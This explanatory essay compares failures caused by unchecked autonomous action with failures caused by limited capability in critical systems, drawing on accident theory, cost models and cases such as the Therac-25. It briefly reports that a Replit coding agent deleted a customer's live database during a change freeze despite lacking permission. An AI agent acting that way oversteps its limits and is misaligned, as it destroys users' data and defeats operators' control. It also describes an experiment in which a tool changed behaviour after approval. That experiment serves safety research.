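# Unchecked Autonomous Action and Insufficient Capability as Causes of Failure in Critical Systems

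## What counts as failure by unchecked action and failure by limited capability

Unchecked autonomous action and insufficient capability are two common explanations for serious accidents with automated systems. A failure by unchecked action occurs when a system is able to do something consequential and nothing stops it in time. A failure by limited capability occurs when the system cannot do its task. For example, it might misread an instrument, miss a pedestrian, or keep operating in conditions it cannot handle. Engineers argued over such cases in aircraft and chemical plants long before artificial intelligence was used there. The argument has become more pressing with AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools.

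It matters which kind of failure occurred because the remedies differ. An emergency stop does not improve a car's ability to recognise a pedestrian, and if nobody at a plant can shut off a pump, a better sensor will not fix that. Wang, Alam and colleagues observe in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) that a deleted database may result from a careless model, excessive authority or a misunderstood task, and each cause needs its own remedy.

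### Capability, autonomy, authority and checks

A critical system is one whose failure can kill people, cause very large losses or stop an essential service. In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) applies the term to systems such as healthcare and transport, where failures endanger safety. The definition here also includes losses and stoppages because a trading program or an agent that runs cloud servers can do great damage without injuring anyone.

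Capability is how reliably a system does its task correctly, including detecting cases it cannot handle. A diagnostic program that is right in nineteen cases out of twenty and refers the twentieth to a doctor is more capable, in this sense, than one that is equally accurate but refers none.

Autonomy is how far a system chooses and carries out steps without a person approving each one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a decision that designers make, separate from what the system is able to do. Authority is what a system is permitted and technically able to change, such as files, valves or bank balances. A system can be able to make a change without being permitted to, and in an accident what matters is what it is able to do. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. The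 agent had no permission to touch the data, but it held working credentials.

Capability, autonomy and authority vary independently. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can call only a calculator, so it has high autonomy and almost no authority. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-repair agent at ExxonMobil with more capability than autonomy. It could find and fix gaps in drilling data by itself, but a person approves its consequential steps because a bad repair can corrupt the data of every system downstream. A second ExxonMobil system, which helps engineers in oil fields, may only give advice, because nobody can undo the choice of a wrongly sized part once it is down the well. Authority can also exceed capability. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*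 that a system may hold broad permissions while performing poorly on long tasks, and that broad access with weak oversight can give even a limited model substantial influence.

A check is anything outside the actor that can stop, limit or reverse its action, such as a person, a device or a rule that software enforces. An instruction to the actor is not a check, because it works only if the actor follows it. Oversight means the checks that people or institutions make before, during or after an action. An unchecked action is a consequential action, by a person or machine, that no effective check could stop in time.

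The words "in time" matter because a person assigned to intervene may be warned too late to do so. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat in the car to intervene, but the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for an operator relying on it to act as a check.

Autonomy and checks are partly linked. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) points out that a system gains autonomy only as outside direction or oversight becomes rarer or weaker. More autonomy therefore means less checking by a person who approves each step, but a pressure valve or a spending cap can keep working however rarely people direct the system. Because a highly autonomous system can still be well checked, evidence about autonomy alone does not establish whether missing checks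 cause accidents.

### Two counterfactual tests

Accident investigators can test whether event A was a cause of event B by supposing that A had not occurred and everything else had stayed the same. If B would not have occurred, A was a necessary causal factor in B. If B would or could have occurred anyway, A was not. *An Example of Why-Because Analysis* uses this test in a worked demonstration of a method for analysing transport accidents. The research group RVS traces the test to the philosopher David Lewis, who proposed it in 1973 and credited David Hume.

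Two counterfactual tests distinguish failure by limited capability from failure by unchecked action. In the **capability test**, an investigator asks whether the harm would have happened if a competent actor had replaced the real one, with the system's authority and existing checks unchanged. In the **oversight test**, the investigator asks whether the harm would have happened with the same actor, faults included, but with a feasible check added. An accident passes a test if the change would have prevented the harm.

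Both tests have precedents. Airlines and hospitals use a "substitution test", similar to the capability test, when they decide whether to discipline someone. In Vietnam Airlines' version, peers judge whether a colleague of equal motivation, skill and training could have made the same mistake. The guide used by the English health trust EPUT includes much the same question. A yes suggests that the person is blameless. Although the substitution test is meant to settle blame, its reasoning also applies to cause, because if a competent replacement would have done the same thing, incompetence did not cause the harm. The oversight test has a precedent in barrier analysis, which examines the defences that should have stood between a danger and its victims. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* lists barrier analysis and counterfactual reasoning among the standard tools for analysing incidents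 in high-technology systems.

Both tests need a realistic benchmark. Nearly every accident could be prevented by an actor who knew everything or a guard who saw everything, so if investigators used those standards, nearly every accident would pass both tests and they would learn nothing. The competent actor must be someone or something realistic, such as a qualified person or the best machine available at the time, working from the same information. A feasible check must be one that the people in charge could have installed beforehand at a bearable cost. Reasonable investigators will set these benchmarks differently, which explains some of their disagreements about causes.

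With AI agents there is a further complication, because the same model may cause harm in one run and not in the next. A single rerun proves little, so the test becomes a comparison of rates. Wang and colleagues write the effect of a hazard, meaning a feature of the surroundings that turns an ordinary action into a harmful one, as

τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

Here h is the harm, H is the hazard, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the condition rather than just observing it. The capability test subtracts a competent actor's harm rate from the real actor's, with the checks unchanged. The oversight test subtracts the harm rate with the check from the rate without it, for the same actor.

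One of the experiments was in effect a test of oversight. A software tool changed its behaviour after the user had approved it. Harm followed in 15 of 16 runs when approval depended on the tool's name alone, and in none of 16 when software compared a digital fingerprint of the tool's description at every call. The check worked even though the model could not detect the danger. This comparison does not show whether a more competent model would have detected the change.

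### A dosing pump

In a hypothetical waterworks, a controller runs a pump that adds chlorine to drinking water, using a sensor that measures how much chlorine remains downstream. The usual dose is 2 milligrams per litre, and the plant has never needed more than 5. One night, deposits foul the sensor and its reading drops almost to zero. The controller acts on the reading without checking it and keeps raising the dose until the pump reaches its maximum of 40. Neither the pump nor the software has a safety limit on the dose, and customers fall ill before the morning shift arrives.

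The capability test keeps the pump unlimited and the control room empty but replaces the faulty controller with a competent one. This controller would recognise that chlorine cannot plausibly disappear while the dose rises twentyfold, hold the last normal dose and call the duty engineer. Nobody would fall ill, so the accident passes the test. The oversight test keeps the faulty controller but adds a stop that holds the pump at 5. The controller still misreads the sensor, but the water stays within the range that the plant has used safely before, so the accident passes this test too. A review the next morning would not have counted as a check, because the water would already have reached people's taps. Zheng and colleagues make the same distinction, classing a change to stored computer code as reversible and a command to an industrial chemical process as irreversible.

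Small changes to the story produce the other results.

| | A feasible check would have stopped the harm | No feasible check would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| **A competent actor would have avoided the harm** | Both causes: the sensor fault is obvious and the pump has no limit. | Capability only: the controller doses 4 when 2 would do, which kills the stock of a fish farm. Any limit that lets the plant work lets this dose through. |
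| **A competent actor would have done the same** | Unchecked action only: the false reading looks exactly like a real fall in chlorine, and only a limit would have helped. | Neither alone: a supplier delivers the wrong chemical under the right label. |

The fish farm would move to the left-hand column if a second sensor were affordable, so the answer depends on what counts as feasible. The bottom right cell covers two different situations. In the first, as with the mislabelled chemical, the cause is something other than unchecked action or limited capability. In the second, neither repair would prevent the failure alone, but both together would. This would happen if the false reading were indistinguishable from a true one and the only feasible check were an alarm that signals the controller to stop. The faulty controller would ignore the alarm, and a competent controller without an alarm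 would have no reason to stop. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, describe the general logic for diseases: some cases need two causes together, so removing either prevents them, while in others either cause is enough, so removing only one does not prevent them.

### Why the shares need not add up to 100%

Accidents that pass both tests count in full towards each cause. Epidemiologists have long known that this kind of counting can make the causes' shares add up to more than 100%. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, illustrate this with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. The rate is 1 case per 100,000 person-years among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 12 among those who do both. Without smoking, the last group's rate would fall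 from 12 to 3, so 75% of its cases are attributable to smoking. Without alcohol, it would fall from 12 to 4, so 67% are attributable to alcohol. The shares add up to 142% because many of the cases needed both. The total can rise further with more causes and "has no upper limit".

AI agents show a similar overlap. Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful runs and had the same model redo the first harmful step in each after a single edit to its context, such as adding a warning or removing pressure from the task. They identified at least one cause in 118 runs, and in 62 of those, two or more different edits each cut the harm by at least half. The edits do not correspond neatly to capability and oversight, so these figures don't measure how many accidents would pass both tests, but they are evidence against assuming that each accident has a single cause.

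Published percentages still often add up to 100, usually because each incident is labelled with only one root cause. Wang and colleagues did this in their catalogue, and where a report named several causes, they chose the one closest to the agent's decision. This rule keeps a catalogue orderly but cannot show where causes overlap. Statisticians can also force a total of 100%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does so with "causal pie weights", which divide cases among different combinations of causes. The overlap matters to somebody choosing between a better controller and a dose limit, because it consists of the accidents that either would have prevented.

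### Three readings of "more"

The claim that one cause matters more than the other can mean that it is a factor in more accidents, that it is a factor in worse accidents, or that the same effort spent on it would prevent more harm. These can give opposite answers. Suppose a hundred pumps like the one above produce fifty small overdoses a year, all below any workable limit, and two large ones that put people in hospital. Poor capability is a factor in all fifty-two overdoses, so it matters more by number of accidents. The missing limit is a factor only in the two large overdoses, but those cause all the injuries. A mechanical stop for each pump may also cost far less than a hundred better controllers, so a buyer with a fixed budget and a duty to prevent injuries would choose the stops.

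Rothman and Greenland point out that the measured strength of a cause depends on how common the other causes it combines with are. If every waterworks fitted a limit on its controller, misread sensors would almost never put anyone in hospital, and capability would look less important even though no controller had improved. Accident figures from an industry with good safeguards are therefore a poor guide to what the same machines would do without them.

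### Two cases outside the simple contrast

A contrast between machines that act too freely and machines that cannot cope leaves out people who act unchecked. One headline reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but Wang and colleagues found that the broadcaster blamed human error after its own investigation. Both tests also apply to people. Such a case may well meet the oversight test, but it is not evidence against autonomous machines.

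Harm can also occur because no machine was there to act, or because one was there but could not act. Uber's test car was a modified Volvo, and Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever the self-driving system was on. The self-driving system had no emergency braking function for imminent crashes because its designers assumed the operator would step in. Checks can also cause such harm. When a Lufthansa A320 landed in a thunderstorm at Warsaw in 1993, its control logic held back the spoilers and reverse thrust for nine seconds after touchdown because the left landing gear had not compressed far enough. The logic was meant to keep these braking devices from deploying in the air. The aircraft ran off the runway and two people died. Speed and a wet runway also contributed. The pump's limit of 5 would have the same drawback if sewage entered the supply and the water needed 10. To test oversight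 fairly, an investigator should therefore ask both whether a check would have prevented the harm and whether removing a check, or giving a machine more authority, would have prevented it.

### The positions in dispute

Some hold that missing checks are the main cause of failure, as Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* does for AI agents. If they are right, limits and approvals should reduce harm even when the machines get no better. Others hold that the main cause is systems that do not work, as Deborah Raji and colleagues have argued for AI products in general. In that case, the same limits would leave most of the harm in place. The psychologist Donald Norman argued decades ago that the fault in automation lies in the interaction between machine and supervisor. If so, a better machine or an added check may help less than expected unless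 the people around it can tell what the machine is doing and have time to respond. Macrae looks beyond the machine and its supervisor, and finds organisational and cultural as well as technological sources of risk in the Uber crash.

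## What accident theory predicts

Norman's claim that the fault lies between machine and supervisor belongs to a body of accident theory that psychologists, sociologists and engineers have developed mainly since the 1980s. Most of them were thinking of control rooms and cockpits, not AI agents. Their theories are relevant to the dispute because they predict what happens when a company improves a machine or adds a check, and some predict that one change will partly undo the other.

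### What automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a designer who considers human operators unreliable and wants to remove them from an industrial plant. The designer automates every task he or she can specify. The operators are left with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, and they must also monitor the automation and take over when it fails. They get these tasks because machines cannot yet do them, not because people do them well, so they end up with an arbitrary collection of hard tasks and little support.

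Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and sets it swinging around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice. Such an operator also has trouble telling whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Because people usually take over after something has gone wrong, they need more skill than usual.

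Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching does not replace this. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. Supervisors also have too little information about the plant's current state. In manually run plants, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over in an emergency has no time to do this and must decide with minimal information.

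Watching for trouble is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect trouble instead, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring operators to write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more basic problem is that a company installs a computer because the computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The supervisor can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable. If the company automated because human judgement was inadequate, it has little reason to prefer the supervisor's judgement when the supervisor and the computer disagree.

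If Bainbridge is right, the capability test and the oversight test are not independent. A waterworks controller that misread its sensor every week would keep the duty engineer in practice. One that misread it once every ten years would be far more capable, but the engineer would probably be worse at handling the fault for lack of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators.

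The argument is about human checks and applies less strongly to devices. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutdown is simple and inexpensive. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. Operators could keep their skills by running the process by hand briefly each shift, or by using a simulator. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that smoothly corrects for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control.

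The evidence she cited on computer assistance was mixed. In one study, performance fell when a computer helped, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another, people controlled a single variable better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Her argument also doesn't imply that automation causes more accidents overall. The theory is better at predicting which accidents will remain than how many. For example, a machine can remove a thousand routine errors but leave people worse prepared for the ten that remain.

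### Machines of intermediate intelligence

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, accepted much of this diagnosis but disagreed that there was too much automation. He considered machines dangerous when they have an intermediate level of intelligence, enough to take over control from people but not enough to handle every abnormality or to keep people informed as a human colleague would. In 1985, for example, the autopilot of a China Airlines 747 compensated for a failing engine until it reached its limit, leaving the crew too little time to find the cause before the aircraft rolled into a dive.

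Norman asked readers to compare a captain who hands control to an autopilot with one who hands it to the first officer. As an engine loses power, the first officer will probably remark that the aircraft needs more and more correction and wonder aloud why, while the autopilot makes the same corrections without reporting them. Norman concluded that the danger comes from missing feedback, and he supported this with a case that involved no automation, in which a captain became incapacitated during a landing approach and the first officer failed to realise it. The accident investigators cited a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground, and the other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

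Norman offered two remedies for machines of intermediate intelligence. Designers could make the machine less intelligent, so that people do more of the work and stay aware of what is happening. Or they could make it more intelligent, so that it notices when it is correcting more than usual and tells the crew. The first remedy reduces autonomy and the second raises capability, so his theory supports both sides of the dispute. Norman leaned towards more capability, saying that the trouble blamed on "overautomation" probably arose because automation was not powerful enough.

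The second remedy was hard to carry out in 1989. Any competent programmer could write a warning for one known problem, such as a fuel imbalance, but nobody knew how to build a machine that would recognise an unfamiliar problem and report it without becoming a nuisance. This is less of an obstacle now that language models can describe their actions in ordinary words, but people can still miss information that is available to them. Autopilots of the time turned the pilots' control wheel as they compensated, so the crew could in principle have seen the trouble. When Norman took part in a simulator replay of a fuel leak, the second officer missed the position of the wheel despite having read the report of the original incident.

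Norman gave no measure of intelligence that designers could use to tell in advance whether a machine was in the dangerous middle. He also acknowledged that aircraft accident rates had been falling as automation spread. A machine in that middle may therefore be safer than the manual system it replaced but still more dangerous than it needs to be.

Giving control back to a person is not always the safe choice either. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) cites Degani's observation that switching off automation in an emergency has sometimes led to disaster because the person recovered too slowly or did the wrong thing, as has leaving it on when it could not cope. The review finds that no level of automation guarantees safety, on a scale that runs from a computer that gives no help to one that acts and ignores the person. Between these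 are computers that act only with approval and computers that allow a limited time for a veto.

### Complexity and tight coupling

Bainbridge and Norman expect that better-designed work would prevent many accidents. The sociologist Perrow is more pessimistic about some systems in *Normal Accidents*. He developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and based it on two properties of a system as a whole.

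The first is interactive complexity, in which parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily understand. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex in this sense. An assembly line is not, because a breakdown in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. The second is tight coupling, in which processes cannot be delayed, steps must follow a fixed order and there is little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can contain it. Dams are tightly coupled but simple, while universities are complex but loosely coupled, since a department can replace an absent teacher or delay a bad decision.

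In a system with both properties, small failures will occasionally combine in a way that defeats the safeguards and confuses the operators. Perrow calls this a system accident. He considers it "normal", even if it is rare, because it follows from the structure of the system. The accident at Three Mile Island involved four failures, including one in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could have handled any one of them on its own. Perrow also describes work by Scott Sagan, who studied near misses in the American nuclear defence system and argued that backup devices may do more harm than good.

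For a system accident, the two tests would often fail to identify a remedy. A competent operator would also have been baffled, and another alarm might have added another unexpected interaction. Giving someone more authority does not solve the problem, because tight coupling requires fast central decisions, while complexity requires discretion for the people close enough to notice what is odd. Perrow doubted that an organisation could provide both. He concluded that societies should abandon some systems with great potential for catastrophe, cut them back sharply, or redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

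By his own account, however, failures of single components are far more common than such accidents, and people could prevent them. He did not count Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as true system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. He argued that preventable accidents persist because of pressure to produce, investigations that blame operators first, and arrangements that leave the public to bear the consequences. Because the theory sets aside four of the best-known disasters of its era, it offers little evidence about whether weak machines or missing checks cause more failures overall.

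*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), disputes the claim that accidents are inevitable. It agrees that redundancy, or fitting duplicates and backups, can backfire. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But the paper criticizes Perrow for treating redundancy as the only engineering remedy. Designers can also replace a dangerous material, separate parts that need not affect one another, or fit an interlock, which makes a dangerous action impossible unless set conditions hold. They can protect people without foreseeing every cause of an accident, as they do by providing lifeboats on a ship.

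Dulac and colleagues are equally critical of a rival school, which holds that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents through training, shared goals and learning. Air traffic control is one of that school's main examples. Dulac and colleagues reply that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers decoupled it, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. This supports Perrow's view that tight coupling makes systems prone to accidents, but weakens his pessimism about preventing them. It also suggests that "add a check" is too coarse a recommendation. The dose limit on the waterworks pump prevents doses above that limit without anyone needing to understand why the controller went wrong, while a second monitor that reads the same fouled sensor adds another part that can mislead.

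### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote that reply, has her own theory of accidents. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats safety as keeping a system within limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses its actions using a process model, which is its internal picture of the state of the process. An accident happens when control fails to keep the system within its limits, whether or not any part has broken.

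Leveson and Thomas use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to identify how each action could be unsafe. They describe its four categories as provably complete. The aircraft examples below are theirs, and those about the chlorine pump apply the same categories.

| How the action is unsafe | Automatic aircraft brakes | Chlorine pump |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not act | The brakes stay off during the landing roll. | The dose stays at 2 when sewage enters the water. |
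| The controller acts when it should not, or by the wrong amount | The brakes come on during a normal take-off. | The dose rises to 40 because of a false reading. |
| It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The brakes come on too long after touchdown. | The dose rises after the sewage has reached people's taps. |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. | The emergency dose continues after the water is clean. |

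Whether an action is unsafe depends on its context. Braking is essential on landing and dangerous during take-off, so a rule that forbids it cannot make the aircraft safe. The first row matters most to the dispute over autonomy. A list of dangerous actions a machine might take covers the second row and perhaps the last two, but it leaves out harm from a machine that does not act, including one that a check prevents from acting. Thomas (2018) points out that the braking software at Warsaw worked as designed. Airbus later reduced the weight the software required on each main landing gear from 6.3 tons to 2, which kept the check but made it less likely to block braking during a real landing.

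Many of the handbook's examples involve no broken part. Car ferries in Washington State once came to a standstill because a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. The ferry's motion triggered the devices, which worked as designed. Examining each component separately would not have revealed the problem, because it came from how they combined. Traditional methods that multiply the failure rates of parts cannot find such problems. They also assume that failures follow a probability distribution, which Leveson and Thomas deny is true of software or people.

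*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI. It notes that an AI system may be the controller in one loop and the thing under control in another, and that it can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still produce a hazard. The analysis covers a simple control loop in operation and does not yet fully deal with systems of several agents or with AI that modifies itself.

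The control view is a sound guide to design, but it does little to settle which cause matters more. Leveson and Thomas count interlocks, staff procedures, regulation, culture and even self-interest as forms of control. Under a definition this broad, nearly every accident is a failure of control, and a controller that misreads a sensor counts just as much as a missing limit on a pump. The method is also deliberately based on the worst case and does not estimate how likely that case is. It can produce a thorough list of ways to fail, but anyone who wants to know what share of accidents each cause accounts for must still apply the two tests to each accident.

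### Two standards for road vehicles

The car industry has separate safety standards for systems that malfunction and systems that are inadequate. ISO 26262, first issued in 2011, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction, for example when a short circuit disables a camera. ISO 21448, issued in 2022, covers hazards from systems that work as built but are inadequate, either because the specification left something out or because the sensors and software cannot handle the conditions. A working camera that cannot detect a pedestrian against low sun falls under ISO 21448. So does foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car steers itself.

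A system can lack a capability it needs because a part has failed or because its design is too limited for the conditions. For example, a car may fail to detect a pedestrian because its camera has stopped working or because glare has blinded a working camera. Engineers can deal with a failed camera by detecting the fault and switching to a backup. To deal with glare, they must improve the car's perception, search for conditions that defeat it, or restrict where the automated function may operate. A trained AI model that makes a bad decision usually has no broken part, so its errors resemble the glare case, and a safety process that looks only for malfunctions would miss most of them.

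Oversight is a remedy in both standards, and in ISO 26262 it also affects how engineers rate a hazard. They consider how severe the injury could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver or someone else could avoid the harm. The last factor relies on a human check. If Bainbridge is right, a driver who has only been supervising is less able to avoid harm than one who has been driving, so a rating that assumes an alert driver will understate the hazard.

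### Choosing between a person and a machine

None of these theories tells a designer how to weigh a machine's mistakes against a person's. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a criterion for one common case, in which either a person or a machine must detect a failure and respond. It compares the expected value of the two choices from the probability of failure, each candidate's rates of misses and false alarms, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. In terms of costs, the comparison can be written as

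E = p × m × M + (1 − p) × f × F

E is the expected cost of a candidate's errors in a given period. The prior probability p is the chance that a failure occurs in that period, before anyone looks for it. The candidate misses a real failure with probability m and raises a false alarm with probability f when nothing is wrong. M is the cost of a miss, counted as the difference from a correct detection, and F is the cost of a false alarm, counted as the difference from correctly doing nothing. The designer calculates E for the person and for the machine and chooses the lower. With subscripts H for the human and A for the automation, the machine is the better choice when

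p × (m_H − m_A) × M > (1 − p) × (f_A − f_H) × F

Suppose a person misses 20% of failures and a machine only 2%, but the machine raises false alarms in 1% of normal periods and the person in 0.1%. If a failure occurs in one period in 100, the machine is the better choice as long as a miss is at least five times as harmful as a false alarm. If a failure occurs in one period in 1,000, a miss must be about fifty times as harmful. Because failures are rarer in the second case, about 91% of the machine's alarms are false, compared with about half in the first.

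Under this rule, accuracy alone does not determine the better choice, because a machine that catches more failures than a person may still be worse where failures are rare and false alarms have serious consequences. But the rule treats error rates as fixed, whereas on Bainbridge's account a person misses a larger share of failures as they become rarer and practice fades. The choice is also seldom strictly between a person and a machine, since a person often investigates the machine's alarms. *Systems with Human Monitors* analyses such pairs and finds that the best alarm setting for the machine alone is not the best for the two together.

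### A simple model of errors and checks

A small model makes the interaction between capability and oversight easier to see. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that every error causes one harm unless a check catches it. Then

expected harms = actions × error rate × share of errors not caught

A system that takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 1% makes 100 errors. If supervisors catch 80% of them, the other 20 cause harm. If a better version halves the error rate, but the supervisors come to trust it and catch only half the errors, it makes 50 errors and 25 cause harm.

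| | Actions | Error rate | Errors caught | Expected harms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original system | 10,000 | 1% | 80% | 20 |
| Original system, better check | 10,000 | 1% | 90% | 10 |
| Better system, same check | 10,000 | 0.5% | 80% | 10 |
| Better system, relaxed supervisors | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50% | 25 |
| Better system, same check, twice the work | 20,000 | 0.5% | 80% | 20 |
| Better system, relaxed supervisors, twice the work | 20,000 | 0.5% | 50% | 50 |

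Halving the error rate and halving the share of missed errors have the same effect, because the formula multiplies the two. The better system reduces harm only if supervisors still catch more than 60% of its errors. Supervisors can therefore become somewhat less vigilant without cancelling the benefit, so the model does not show that better machines are self-defeating.

The catch rate can also fall even if supervisors stay just as vigilant. Suppose 60 of the original 100 errors were obvious and supervisors caught all of them, while the other 40 were subtle and supervisors caught half. The 20 errors they missed caused harm. If a new version eliminates 50 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, the catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, and 20 errors still cause harm, because supervisors would have caught all the eliminated errors anyway. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide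 to safety unless one knows which errors were eliminated.

More delegation can also cancel an improvement. Companies tend to give a better system more to do, and if they double its work while the supervisors relax, the expected harms rise from 20 to 50. The overall effect depends on who did the extra 10,000 actions before. If nobody did, there are 30 more harms. If people did them with an error rate of 3% and colleagues caught 80% of the errors, they were already causing 60 harms, so the total falls from 80 to 50. A count of accidents involving only the new system would still show a rise from 20 to 50.

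Multiplying the miss rates of two checks may overstate how much the second one helps. If each check independently misses 20% of errors, only 4% get past both, and the original system causes 4 harms instead of 20. But if both checks rely on the same sensor, the second may miss half of what the first missed, which leaves 10 harms. Perrow lists such shared dependencies among the features of a complex system.

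### What checks cost

Checks also delay good actions and sometimes refuse them. Adding these costs gives

total cost = N × [e × (1 − c) × L + (1 − e) × r × W + d]

N is the number of actions, e the error rate and c the share of errors that the check catches. L is the loss from each harm, r the share of good actions that the check wrongly refuses, W the cost of each wrong refusal and d the cost of delay per action. Suppose each harm costs £1,000, the check wrongly refuses 2% of good actions, each wrong refusal costs £10, and delay costs 10 pence per action. The original system then costs £22,980, made up of £20,000 in harms, £1,980 in wrong refusals and £1,000 in delay.

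Either a better system or a stricter check can halve the harms. The better system with the same check brings the total cost to £12,990. The original system with a stricter check, which catches 90% of errors but refuses 5% of good actions and doubles the delay, brings it to £16,950. The better system therefore costs less overall if obtaining it adds less than £3,960. The stricter check costs more because it spreads refusals and delays across nearly 10,000 good actions to catch ten more errors. If each harm cost only £100, the stricter check would raise the total from £4,980 to £7,950.

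But if supervisors relax and the catch rate falls to 50%, the better system costs £27,990, more than the original. So improving the system is better than improving the check when supervisors stay vigilant, when good actions are numerous and costly to interrupt, or when no feasible check can recognise the errors, as with the small overdoses that killed the fish. Improving the check is better when the check does not depend on anyone's attention, when it rarely blocks good actions, or when nobody knows how to make the system more reliable. The pump's dose limit meets the first two of these conditions, while an approval prompt, which requires a person to confirm each action, often meets neither.

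The calculation changes again when a wrong refusal can injure someone, for example by stopping the pump from delivering an emergency dose. Suppose one in twenty wrong refusals causes harm. In the original system, a check that catches 80% of errors and refuses 2% of good actions prevents 80 harms and causes about 10. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the same check prevents 8 harms and still causes about 10. Assuming all harms are equally bad, the check does more harm than good once the error rate drops below roughly 0.125%. If the errors it stops could poison a town and its wrong refusals cause only minor injuries, the check is worth keeping even at error rates well below that.

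## What investigations of single accidents found

Accident investigators reconstruct failures from recorders, logs, documents and interviews before naming causes. Many define a cause much as the two counterfactual tests do. The Indonesian report on the 2018 Lion Air crash, excerpted in World of Aviation, defines a contributing factor as an action, omission, event or condition whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less serious. Some investigators also simulate what would have happened with a different machine or an extra safeguard.

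### Machines that acted with too few checks

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that treated patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times as strong as in electron mode at a metal target. A filter then weakened the X-rays and spread them out. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could kill the patient. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had fitted its earlier Therac-20 with protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of the software. In the Therac-25, AECL left most of this protection to the software.

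Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 massively overdosed six patients, three of whom died of complications from the overdose. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files. In the best-documented accident, in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray, realized she had meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. The software needed about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and because of a programming error it did not register corrections made during most of that time. As a result, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings.

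The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The screen showed that the patient had received 6 units of radiation instead of 202, but the reading was wrong because the beam had overwhelmed the instrument that measured the dose. The operator pressed a key to proceed, as she usually did when the machine paused. The second dose hit the patient as he was getting up to find help. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later. His doctor had prescribed 180 rads, and later simulations put the dose at between 16,500 and 25,000 rads.

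The operator was supposed to act as a check, but she could not detect the overdose and had good reason to ignore the message. Such messages were common, and a therapist at another clinic counted an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Her instructors had told her that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault and also told the hospital that an overdose was virtually impossible. Three weeks later she made the same correction for another patient, who also died. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then practised with her until he could type fast enough to produce the error at will.

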